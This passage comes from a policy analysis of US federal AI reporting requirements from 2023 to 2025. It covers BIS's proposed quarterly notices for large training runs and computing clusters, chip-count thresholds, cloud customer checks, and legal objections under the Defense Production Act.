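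Still, BIS can keep individual answers secret without keeping the whole study secret. It published combined results from its survey of the US space industry, including reports on small businesses, employment and the effects of export controls. That survey had well over a thousand respondents, so a total revealed little about any one of them. With perhaps a dozen AI companies, some of which publish their own test results, a reader could often work out from combined results which company gave which answer. This is a good reason to withhold even averages of sensitive answers, but it hardly applies to the number of letters BIS sent.

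BIS may also have had too little time to complete the AI survey. It began the space survey in June 2012 and announced that it had finished its analysis in February 2015, 32 months later. At that pace, results from the AI survey would have been ready in September 2026, about 20 months after a new president revoked the order.

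## The proposed quarterly reports of September 2024 and their end in January 2025

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a standing rule to follow up its January survey. The rule would have become section 702.7 of the bureau's survey regulations, and the public had 30 days to comment. In its announcement, BIS called the reports vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule, like the order, would have required companies only to report.

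### What a filer would have had to do

The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone else located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It would still have applied to a US company that trained its models abroad, but a French company training in France would not have had to report to BIS. The proposal counted universities and research centres as companies.

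The proposal required anyone covered to notify BIS of a training run using more than 10^26 operations, or of acquiring a large computing cluster. This trigger was simpler than the order's wording because a developer only had to count operations, not judge whether its model was dangerous enough to be a dual-use foundation model. The Federal Register text also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have halved a developer's total, making a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations appear to be below the threshold.

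Notices were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to list the runs and cluster purchases planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the filer had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the filer had 14 days to correct it, and another 14 if the correction was also incomplete. The filer had seven days to respond to questions seeking to clarify an answer, and BIS could extend that deadline on request. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send questions or read the replies.

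The questions had to cover the subjects named in the order, such as training plans, security and red-team results, but BIS could add others. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought this open list would give BIS very broad powers to gather information. It also meant that, while a notice might take a few lines, a company could not know how long the answers would take until the questions arrived.

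### A training run planned for August

Suppose the rule had been in force at the start of 2025, and a developer was already planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations from August 12 to mid-September. The proposal did not specify when BIS would act, so the dates of its actions in this example are assumptions.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 15 | The notice covers plans up to July 15, so it need not mention the run |
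| April 15 | The notice covers plans up to October 15 and must list the run |
| May 1 | BIS sends its questions (assumed) |
| May 31 | Deadline for the answers |
| June 10 | BIS tells the developer that an answer is incomplete (assumed) |
| June 24 | Deadline for the corrected answer |
| July 1 | BIS asks for a clarification (assumed) |
| July 8 | Deadline for the clarification |
| July 15 | The next notice lists the run again, because it is still to come |
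| August 12 | Training begins |
| October 15 | The notice reports the run as an activity of the past quarter |

BIS would have learned of the run almost four months before it began and would have had complete answers five weeks before. BIS could not have delayed the run or attached conditions to it. The developer could have started training with questions still unanswered, as long as it met the deadlines.

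If the developer had no further runs or cluster purchases to report, it would still have had to email BIS each quarter to say so. After seven such statements, the last on July 15, 2027, it could have stopped emailing until it had something new to report.

BIS would have received this much warning only if the developer decided early. If the developer had not decided on the run until May 1, its first notice would have been the one due July 15, and its answers to questions sent on August 1 would not have been due until August 31, well after training had begun. If it had decided on July 16, BIS would have heard nothing until October 15, a month after the run ended. It was also unclear whether the October notice had to cover a finished run. The explanatory part of the proposal said that reports would cover the past quarter as well as future plans, but the paragraph on the contents of a notice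 mentioned only plans.

### How often to report

Most business commenters asked for fewer reports. CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer and internet companies, wanted them once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It argued that BIS would struggle to review so much material every quarter. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also proposed one or two reports a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked for annual reports only. According to Bullock, the AI developer Anthropic preferred two a year and more time to answer.

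Under these changes, BIS would have lost much of its advance warning. With notices in January and July, it would have first heard of the August run four weeks before the run began. If BIS had sent questions the same day and the company had 60 days to respond, the answers would have been due in mid-September, when training was ending. With one notice a year, in January, the run would not have appeared until the following year, unless BIS also extended the planning period from six months to twelve. Companies whose plans change quickly would find a twelve-month forecast difficult.

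Safety organisations were more worried about what developers might do between reports. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that researches the risks of advanced AI, accepted the quarterly schedule but wanted developers to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. It warned that developers might otherwise start risky runs just after filing a report. It also suggested matching the reporting interval to the typical length of large training runs. Chaudhry (2024) shows the need for such a rule in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the comment of the Future of Life Institute, another safety nonprofit, by calculating that a cluster just large enough to require reporting could complete 10^26 operations in 11 days at full speed. Real clusters run slower, but a whole run could still begin and end between two reports.

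Other proposals concerned model capabilities. Chaudhry asked for notice of unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovery, and Palisade Research wanted developers to report major improvements with imminent security implications within five days. The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, likewise recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule to capture sudden breakthroughs. These duties would be harder to enforce than MIRI's, because a company can reasonably dispute whether a capability was unforeseen or an improvement major. A duty to report unplanned runs above 10^26 operations leaves much less room for dispute and would not burden a developer that had planned ahead.

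### What the reports would have cost

BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, and the number of companies above the thresholds at between zero and 15. With 15 companies, that comes to

5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours per company per year,

or about 83 hours a quarter. One person would spend roughly eight working weeks a year on the reports. The Chamber described 333 hours as the maximum that BIS expected of each company, but it is actually the minimum. Five companies sharing the same total would each spend 1,000 hours. The number of filers could also exceed 15, because a company with plans had to file even if it had not yet crossed a threshold.

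All three business groups called the estimate too low. The Chamber said the work would involve the people who manage the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. The criticism is fair because BIS had not said how much time it allowed for notices, answers or corrections, or for the different teams. But none of the groups offered its own figure, although some of their members probably had a good idea of the true number because BIS had already sent a questionnaire to the leading developers.

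The estimate also left out wages and the government's time for reading the reports. At an assumed $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000, or roughly 0.1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler gave as the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations. Even ten times as many hours would cost only about 1%. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a group that supported the rule, was therefore probably right to call compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models. SIIA's fear for start-ups also seems inconsistent with the threshold, since a start-up that can afford such a run can afford to pay someone to report it. The time required of the few specialists who understand a new model's training and security might be a heavier burden, but the hourly estimate does not capture that.

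### Keeping the information safe

BIS would have learned from a notice when a company intended to train its next leading model, which is valuable information to competitors, yet the proposal relied on ordinary email for notices. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, a common precaution, doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the inbox, because they get both. It suggested a secure portal like the one software suppliers already use to send security declarations to the US cybersecurity agency. CCIA also wanted something safer than email, and the Center for AI Policy proposed an encrypted file-sharing service. BIS could have fixed most of this problem without changing the duty, because the rule would have let it choose another method for the detailed answers.

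The business groups also wanted BIS to state that the reports, like its survey answers, were exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Commenters disagreed more about how much BIS should collect. CCIA and SIIA argued that it should hold only what it strictly needed. MIRI replied in effect that secrecy did not justify weak oversight, and proposed many further questions, including ones about unpublished advances in training methods, internal forecasts of future capabilities and details of employees who had recently left. It wrote that some of these secrets needed protection comparable to that of weapons designs. It recommended three levels of confidentiality: the strictest for technical secrets and the location of model weights, a middle level for test results that certain other agencies could see, and the lowest for information that could do little harm if it leaked.

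This would solve only part of the problem. A file of every leading developer's best training methods would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, and BIS did not need those methods to learn that a large run was coming. IAPS went further than MIRI on sharing and suggested that BIS might become a clearing house, sorting reports and passing safety information to other bodies. More people able to act on the information would then see it, but it could also leak from more places.

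According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify that safe, reliable AI remained available. Egan, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden noted in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* that the information could also shape future export controls on the models. A developer might therefore report a new model and later be barred from offering it in some countries.

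### What counts as a training run

The proposal defined training, or a training run, as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power, and explicitly included fine-tuning. CCIA found the definition unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies need not report.

Suppose that a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and later 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but if each stage is a separate "process", neither is large enough to report. The definition can be read either way, and counting the stages separately would give developers a reason to divide their work into stages. BIS could have closed this gap by adding up all the training that leads to one model.

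CCIA and SIIA both recommended the counting principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had agreed on since the January survey. Common principles would have made the reports comparable, but they would also have left the method of measurement largely to the companies that had to report. BIS would therefore have needed to check that the method covered the fastest-growing kinds of training.

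MIRI thought that compute was still the best measure available but that 10^26 would not remain the right number. It cited research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take an eighth as many two years later, or about 1.3 × 10^25. MIRI also pointed to OpenAI's o1, which performed better when it used more compute to answer a question. A count of training operations does not include that compute.

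The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) favored basing the reporting duty on a model's performance instead of its training compute. This would cover small but very capable models, but it would lose the advance notice that a compute threshold gives.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also worried about open-source projects, in which many informal contributors may share the work and nobody clearly owns the result. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, argued more generally that officials should consider open source. Few informal groups could have afforded a training run above the threshold, so the objection is stronger against the follow-up questions. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may hold a copy, and a question about who possesses them has no useful answer.

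### Checking what companies reported

BIS would have relied on each company to count its own operations and describe its own models. Palisade Research, IAPS and Chaudhry proposed a channel for employees to contact BIS without going through their employer. Palisade wanted companies to confirm that their secrecy agreements did not prevent this. It also suggested that BIS interview employees from several teams every quarter.

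In an interview, an engineer could reveal that a company had left a planned run out of its notice, which BIS would struggle to discover from the notices alone. But regular staff interviews would have been far more intrusive than a quarterly email. They would also have weakened the argument that the rule was merely a survey, although section 705 allows the government to take testimony.

### The end of the rule

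Bullock expected the rule to survive in some amended form unless the next administration scrapped it. He found that none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting as such, and he thought a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of them. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected, arguing that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law. Bullock replied that nothing in the act limits section 705 to one-time surveys, such as BIS's 1994 survey of artificial intelligence.

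The developers' restraint does not necessarily mean they supported the rule. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the executive order, and the election was less than four weeks after comments closed. A company that disliked the rule could wait for the result before suing or publicly arguing with its regulator.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal in mid-November. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The comment period had ended 101 days earlier, but BIS had not issued a final rule, so no company ever owed it a quarterly notice. If BIS had issued one by the end of 2024, the first notices might have been due on January 15, five days before the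 revocation.

A final rule would have been harder to remove, because revoking an order does not by itself repeal a regulation that rests on an act of Congress. BIS would normally have had to propose the repeal and invite comments. In the meantime, a hostile administration could still have made the rule almost useless by not sending questions or pursuing anyone who failed to file. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have protected them better.

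The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect reports, so the Commerce Department was no longer required to do so. But it left section 705 unchanged, and the department could still have sent AI companies another survey for as long as the act remained in force.

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It is uncertain whether this led BIS to formally withdraw the proposal, but it makes little practical difference, because a proposed rule binds nobody and an agency can leave it unfinished.

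There is also no public account of what happened to the survey answers. The Defense Production Act made them confidential, so they remained confidential after the order was revoked. BIS probably kept them, because federal agencies generally may not destroy records outside an approved schedule, but that does not make it likely that anyone used them. The changes requested in SIIA's comment suggest that the questionnaire had covered scores on general benchmarks, pauses in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. By the time of the revocation, the answers were about a year old, and benchmark scores in particular become outdated quickly.

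## Reporting by owners and operators of large computing clusters

Executive Order 14110 required reports from the owners of large computing clusters as well as from developers. A training run lasts weeks or months and leaves little trace outside the building, but the chips, cooling equipment and power lines stay in place for years. Sites can also be identified before they begin operating. Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centres, lists Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana from December 2024, although it still had no AI computing capacity in April 2026. An authority that knew of such a site would know where a very large run could take place, perhaps before any developer had planned one.

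Officials can also check developers' reports against owners' reports. If a developer reports a run of 10^26 operations but no reported cluster could have carried it out, either an owner has failed to report or the developer's figure is wrong.

### What counted as a cluster

The text of the order, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set an interim definition with three conditions:

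- the machines stand together in a single data centre;
- a network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them, directly or through one another;
- they have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The network condition exists because chips training a model together must constantly exchange results. Servers without a fast network can run many small jobs but are poorly suited to training a large model.

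Any individual, company or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

In its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the wording about a single data centre. It did not explain the new speed. AI servers commonly use links of 400 Gbit/s, while 100 Gbit/s is ordinary in data centres, so BIS probably wanted to exclude general-purpose sites. But an owner can upgrade the network after building the site, so a site could become reportable without adding chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such an upgrade at roughly 10–20% of the system's total cost.

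The proposed rule also suited cluster owners less well than developers. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the proposed rule referred to "coming into possession" of one, which might not include an owner who had bought everything earlier and planned no more purchases. BIS would have sent follow-up questions after each quarterly notice, and these had to cover training, model weights, test results and other safety or security concerns. They did not have to cover location or computing power, though BIS could have added those topics. A cloud company with no models of its own would have had little to say about most of the required topics.

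### How many chips reach the threshold

Neither definition specified a number format, and this affects the result more than anything else in the wording. AI chips can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and they typically work about twice as fast with 8. For the H100, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a top speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. The number of chips needed is therefore

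10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500.

At 16 bits it is about 101,000. NVIDIA's B200, a newer chip now common in large AI data centres, is rated at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits.

| Chip | Number format | Operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,400 |
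| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,200 |

These speeds exclude "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip part of the work when enough of the numbers are zero. NVIDIA normally advertises the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high. The order did not specify whether to include sparsity or which number format to use, so an owner could have put the threshold anywhere from about 25,000 to 101,000 H100s. BIS added the words "without sparsity" in 2024, which raised the bottom of that range to about 50,500 but still did not specify the number format.

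"Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format a chip supports, while "for training AI" suggests the format developers use in practice. In 2023 the two readings could have given different chip counts, because 8-bit training was still uncommon. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, so both readings give the lower chip counts. If developers move to 4-bit training, which the B200 can perform even faster, the number of chips that triggers reporting will fall again without any change in the law.

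Whether anyone had to report in September 2024 depended on whether computing speed was measured in 8-bit or 16-bit format. Epoch AI states each site's capacity as the number of H100s that would match its 8-bit speed. It estimates that three sites had passed the 8-bit threshold of 50,500 by the middle of that month: Google's at Papillion and New Albany, and Colossus 1, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). None had passed the 16-bit threshold, which Colossus 1 would have missed by about 1,100 chips if it had exactly 100,000 H100s. This may help to explain why BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds.

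By the end of May 2026, 32 sites in the same table had passed the threshold at 8 bits. If their chips ran half as fast at 16 bits, 22 would have passed it in that format. The choice of format now mainly affects how many sites pass, because every named owner of the other ten also owned one of the 22. Thirty of the 32 sites had nine named owners between them, including Alibaba, and the other two had no named owner. A cluster duty would therefore still have fallen on few companies, although a site is not always one cluster and some of the estimates are close to the threshold.

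### From speed to a training run

A cluster at the threshold is large enough to cross the order's model threshold in about a month. If its chips achieve 40% of their top speed in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

If the cluster reaches 10^20 operations per second only at 8-bit precision and the developer trains at 16-bit, the run takes about 58 days. A cluster half the size, which has no duty to report, takes the same time at 8-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, so a two-month wait would do little to deter a developer. The cluster threshold therefore covers sites that can finish such a run quickly but excludes many slower sites that could also complete it.

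The largest sites far exceed the threshold. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's capacity as equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s, or about 29 times the threshold at 8-bit precision. If the whole site trained one model at 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in about a day. Officials who know of such a site can infer that its users are able to cross the model threshold whenever they like, but they need reports from developers to learn what those users are doing.

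### Owner, operator and tenant

Several companies can be involved in the same cluster. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle owns the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owns the Helios site and is building it for Microsoft. Microsoft also sells cloud services, so the developer that trains a model there may be one of Microsoft's customers.

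The order's verbs, "acquire, develop, or possess", could cover more than one of these companies. Oracle acquired the chips at Abilene, Crusoe arguably helped develop the cluster, and a tenant with exclusive use for years might count as possessing it. Duplicate reports would do little harm, because an authority could match them by address. It would be worse if no company reported because each thought the duty fell on another.

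Even a correct report from Oracle would not have had to mention OpenAI, because the order required reports to give a cluster's location and computing power but not its users. BIS could have asked developers about planned training, but it could have matched a training run to a cluster only if the developer volunteered the site's name or the owner volunteered the tenant's. A clearer rule would put the duty on the company that owns the chips, which has the purchase records, and require it to name each tenant that uses a large share of the cluster.

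Tenants' shares matter because owners often divide a site. Suppose three developers each rent a third of a cluster capable of 2.4 × 10^20 operations per second. The owner has to report the cluster, but no tenant's share reaches the threshold. If the owner separates the three parts so that no fast network joins them, it can argue that it no longer has a reportable cluster. Each tenant could still perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days.

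The 2024 proposal covered the foreign branches of US organisations, so its reach abroad also depended on ownership. Epoch AI's table includes an Oracle site at Batam in Indonesia and a larger site in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya, with no owner or user listed for the Malaysian site. BIS could have expected a report on Batam if Oracle's US company or one of its branches held the chips. It might never have learned of the Malaysian site, even if an American developer rented all of it.

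### Runs spread over several sites

Under the order's definition, a company with two data centres, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, did not have to report either of them, even if it trained one model on both. This was already a practical problem. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained across several clusters. They expect the practice to spread because it is becoming hard to find enough electricity in one place. If past trends continue, the leading cluster of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors supply.

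The 2024 wording would have counted these two data centres as one cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 if a network of over 300 Gbit/s connected them. But it might also have been too broad. A large cloud company has fast links between many of its sites, so on a literal reading its whole network could be one cluster with no single location. BIS did not say whether a private line between cities was "data center networking".

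Pilz and colleagues also had to decide what counts as one cluster when they built their dataset. They considered counting the chips in one building, on one campus, within a fixed distance such as five miles, or in any system able to train a large model. They chose the campus, partly because companies almost never publish the network details needed for the last option. A regulator that can demand those details could use that option. It could also ask each owner for its total across all sites, so that owners could not avoid reporting by dividing a cluster.

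No version of the definition covers machines connected only by slow links. Some newer training methods exchange data rarely enough to work without a fast network, and in those cases only the developer's duty applies.

### Clusters that only serve models

Many large clusters run finished models for customers and do no training. Both definitions would still have covered these clusters, because coverage depended on what the machines could do. This approach makes sense because an owner can switch chips from serving to training much faster than it can build a new site, and a rule based on current use would require a new report each time the work changed.

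The drawback is that officials would receive reports on sites that never train a model, and the threshold is a poor measure of how much such a site can serve. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Pilz and colleagues cite NVIDIA's H20, which matches the H100 in some of this work with a seventh of the raw computing speed. An owner would need around 350,000 H20s to reach the threshold at 8 bits, so a site with 200,000 of them could serve a huge number of users without having to report. That is acceptable if the aim is to find places where someone could train a new model, but less so if officials also want to know where someone could run thousands of copies of a dangerous one.

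### Checks on cloud customers

A report on a cluster does not identify who rents it, a gap that two proposals from 2024 were meant to fill. In the first, published on January 29, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help in cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2024). Each report would disclose the training run and give the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses and means of payment. Foreign firms that resold US cloud services would have to pass on the same information about their own customers.

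Commerce left the definition of a reportable model to later notices. The order's interim definition required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster meeting the 2023 definition. A foreign customer using two smaller data centres could therefore have trained a model of any size without meeting that interim definition.

A cloud company would have broken the rule if it knew, or should have known, of a reportable transaction and failed to report it. Intentional violations could have led to criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more likely have led to civil penalties.

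Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably do not resell cloud computing. Commerce expected each firm to spend 12 hours reading the rule, costing $1,806, and 80 hours designing its identity checks, costing $9,440. Most of this work was unrelated to AI, because the checks applied to foreign customers in general. A rule limited to customers able to train a model using 10^26 operations would have affected far fewer firms.

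The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on its proposed rule until April 29, 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports but not the instruction to require identity checks, which came from an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021.

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have covered domestic as well as foreign customers. It used the 2023 definition's thresholds of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second, but did not require the cluster to be in a single data centre. Anyone operating such a cluster would have needed written procedures for customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, which in most cases meant one trained with more than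 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train such a model.

An analysis by the California State Assembly described these as "know your customer" requirements that included being able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train an advanced model. Having to maintain that ability is a safety duty, even if the operator never has to use it. The bill passed both houses in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* now lists it as defunct.

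### Rules made for other purposes

The EU's AI Act has no threshold for clusters, but EU energy law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 500 kilowatts powers about 330 chips, so the energy rules cover much smaller sites than the US definitions did. The rules are in force, but the reports are about electricity and efficiency. An official would still need the type and number of chips to work out how large a model a site could train.

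The US government also gets some information about clusters abroad from export licence applications, which have to say where the chips are going. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required licences for exports to many more countries, but in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. An American company does not need an export licence for chips it installs in the United States.

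### What outsiders can already see

Outside researchers already know a good deal about large clusters without relying on mandatory reporting. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites have large cooling units outdoors. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. It uses that figure to estimate the power of the computers and then the probable number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

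The method can also produce wrong estimates. Epoch AI at first put the power of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken the type of cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is more than accurate enough to show that Colossus 2 is above the threshold. But a site with an estimated 60,000 H100-equivalents could have anywhere from 43,000 to 84,000 within that margin, so it could be above or below the threshold.

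Coverage of large clusters has improved quickly. Pilz and colleagues collected about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and estimated that they had found only 10–20% of total capacity. By their estimates, they had found 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of the capacity of Amazon's cloud division and none of Apple's. The largest cluster in their data for June 2024 belonged to Meta and had 24,576 H100s. Epoch AI's later research puts Google's Papillion site at more than three times that size by August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026, and Epoch AI's tracker had 99 by late November. Earlier that month, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%.

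The order asked owners to report the existence, location and total power of each cluster, the facts that outsiders can discover most easily. For the largest sites, a report would mainly have replaced a good estimate with an exact number. That number might even have been more out of date than the estimate, since Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts within November 2026, faster than a quarterly report could have shown.

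Reports would have added more information about medium-sized sites. Epoch AI finds data centres below 100 megawatts harder to discover, and a cluster can cross the threshold well below that level. A cluster of 50,500 H100s needs about 75 megawatts at the power efficiency of Colossus in 2025, and the same computing speed takes about 43 megawatts with the newer hardware at Colossus 2. Some Amazon buildings that can house tens of thousands of AI chips also have no visible cooling fans.

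An owner also knows which buildings share a fast network, who rents the machines and how much each tenant uses, none of which satellites can show. Epoch AI says that rental arrangements are often secret and that it sometimes cannot tell who uses a site. The 2024 model registry proposal left out the location of data centres because the information could leak, but anyone can now look up many of these sites on Epoch AI's map. Who the tenants are and how much each uses is much more sensitive, because a competitor could use this information to estimate the size of a developer's next model.

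## The dispute over asking for safety test results, 2023 to 2025

Permits, satellite images and cloud invoices can show where a large cluster is and roughly how much training it can do, but not whether a model trained there would help someone make a weapon or how easily a thief could copy its weights. Under its 2023 order, the US government asked companies for both kinds of information, and most of the legal and political objections were to the safety questions.

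### Compute facts and safety facts

A compute fact describes the size, timing or location of a training run or cluster. A safety fact describes how a developer protects its model, what tests have found, or what the developer has done about the findings. The table shows how the 2023 order and the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024 treated each type of fact.

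| Information | Kind | Order of 2023 | Proposed rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Compute | Required | Quarterly notice of planned runs |
| Large clusters | Compute | Existence, location and total power | Quarterly notice; follow-up questions need not cover location or power |
| Protection of the training process | Safety | Required | Follow-up questions |
| Who holds the weights and how they protect them | Safety | Required | Follow-up questions |
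| Red-team results and mitigations | Safety | Required | Follow-up questions |
| Other information on safety, reliability or national security | Safety | Not listed | Follow-up questions |

Under the proposed rule, a company's quarterly email to BIS would have contained only information about compute. Safety information would have come later, in the company's answers to BIS's questions. The email would have been due for any training run above 10^26 operations, even for a weather-forecasting model, while most of the listed safety questions concerned dual-use foundation models. BIS could therefore have kept the email requirement and dropped the questions without redesigning the scheme.

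### What widened after 2023

The US scheme covered safety from the start. The executive order that Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report red-team results and the security of their model weights, and to describe their mitigations. The scheme therefore does not fit the criticism that such schemes begin by counting chips and expand into supervising safety.

The topic in the last row of the table is missing from the order's own list, which ends with red-team results. The proposal in the Federal Register nevertheless attributes it to the order as a fourth topic, "other information" on the safety and reliability of models, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns. A few lines later, the proposal still refers to "obligations 1–3", which suggests that somebody added the fourth topic late in the drafting. The topic has no obvious limit, so BIS could have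 used it to ask about a foreign investor, a quarrel among the safety staff or a model well below the threshold. The proposal also allowed questions outside all four topics.

BIS planned to collect the answers to these questions under an existing approval for industrial surveys, which typically ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. Some of those surveys include "a few non-standard questions", according to the Federal Register. Questions about the number and size of computing clusters would fit in an ordinary survey of productive capacity, but most of the safety questions would have been non-standard.

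When BIS moved from a single survey to quarterly reports, it was belatedly following the order, which had called for information "on an ongoing basis", rather than expanding the requirements again.

Official descriptions of the scheme also emphasised safety from early on. After the White House announcement of January 2024, the trade publication SC Media reported that AI developers now had to give the government their test results. John Allison of the software security company Checkmarx told the magazine he wanted details of how officials would use the information. The September proposal described two different uses for it. The legal justification concerned supplying the defence industry, but the explanation of the quarterly schedule said it would provide "timely information on the safety and security of large AI models". Someone who read only the second passage could reasonably have thought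 the rule was meant for general AI oversight.

### The case against using a defence law

Mehra (2025) set out a detailed legal objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief the Mercatus Center published in the month Trump revoked the order. The views in it are her own. She accepts that section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information, is broadly worded. He may require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". But the reports must serve "the enforcement or the administration" of the act, and in her reading the act exists to make essential goods and services available for national defence.

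The act defines national defence as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. Congress later added emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection. Mehra argues that presidents have mostly used the act for tangible needs, such as the Trans-Alaska pipeline, rare earth minerals and ventilators. She thinks its use had already gone too far when Trump invoked it to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden invoked it to speed up baby formula production. She adds that AI was not in short supply, since by her figures the market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. She concludes that the reports were mainly preparation for future regulation.

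Her account of the order's purposes is the weakest part of the argument. She cites fraud, bias, lost jobs and the labelling of AI-generated content, but these come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The tests named in section 4.2 dealt with biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Biological weapons and attacks on software are much closer to homeland security than bias is. She also does not answer the defence rationale that BIS had published four months earlier. However, the proposed rule gave her some support because it defined red-teaming to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". BIS could therefore have asked for test results on discrimination, which have little to do with defence production.

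Mehra also expected trouble under the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. To show economic significance, she had no cost figures and relied on the likely need for specialist staff and the risk of delayed products. At $200 an hour, BIS's estimate of the total burden comes to about $1 million a year. Courts have applied the doctrine to rules costing billions, so even ten times that amount would be small. To show political significance, she cited 694 AI-related bills introduced in 45 states in 2024. Those bills show a lively debate about AI in general, but few can have concerned confidential reports from at most 15 companies.

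She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) for a clear link between an order and its statute, but that case also supports her less than it appears to. The appeals court struck down President Clinton's order on replacing striking workers because it conflicted with federal labour law.

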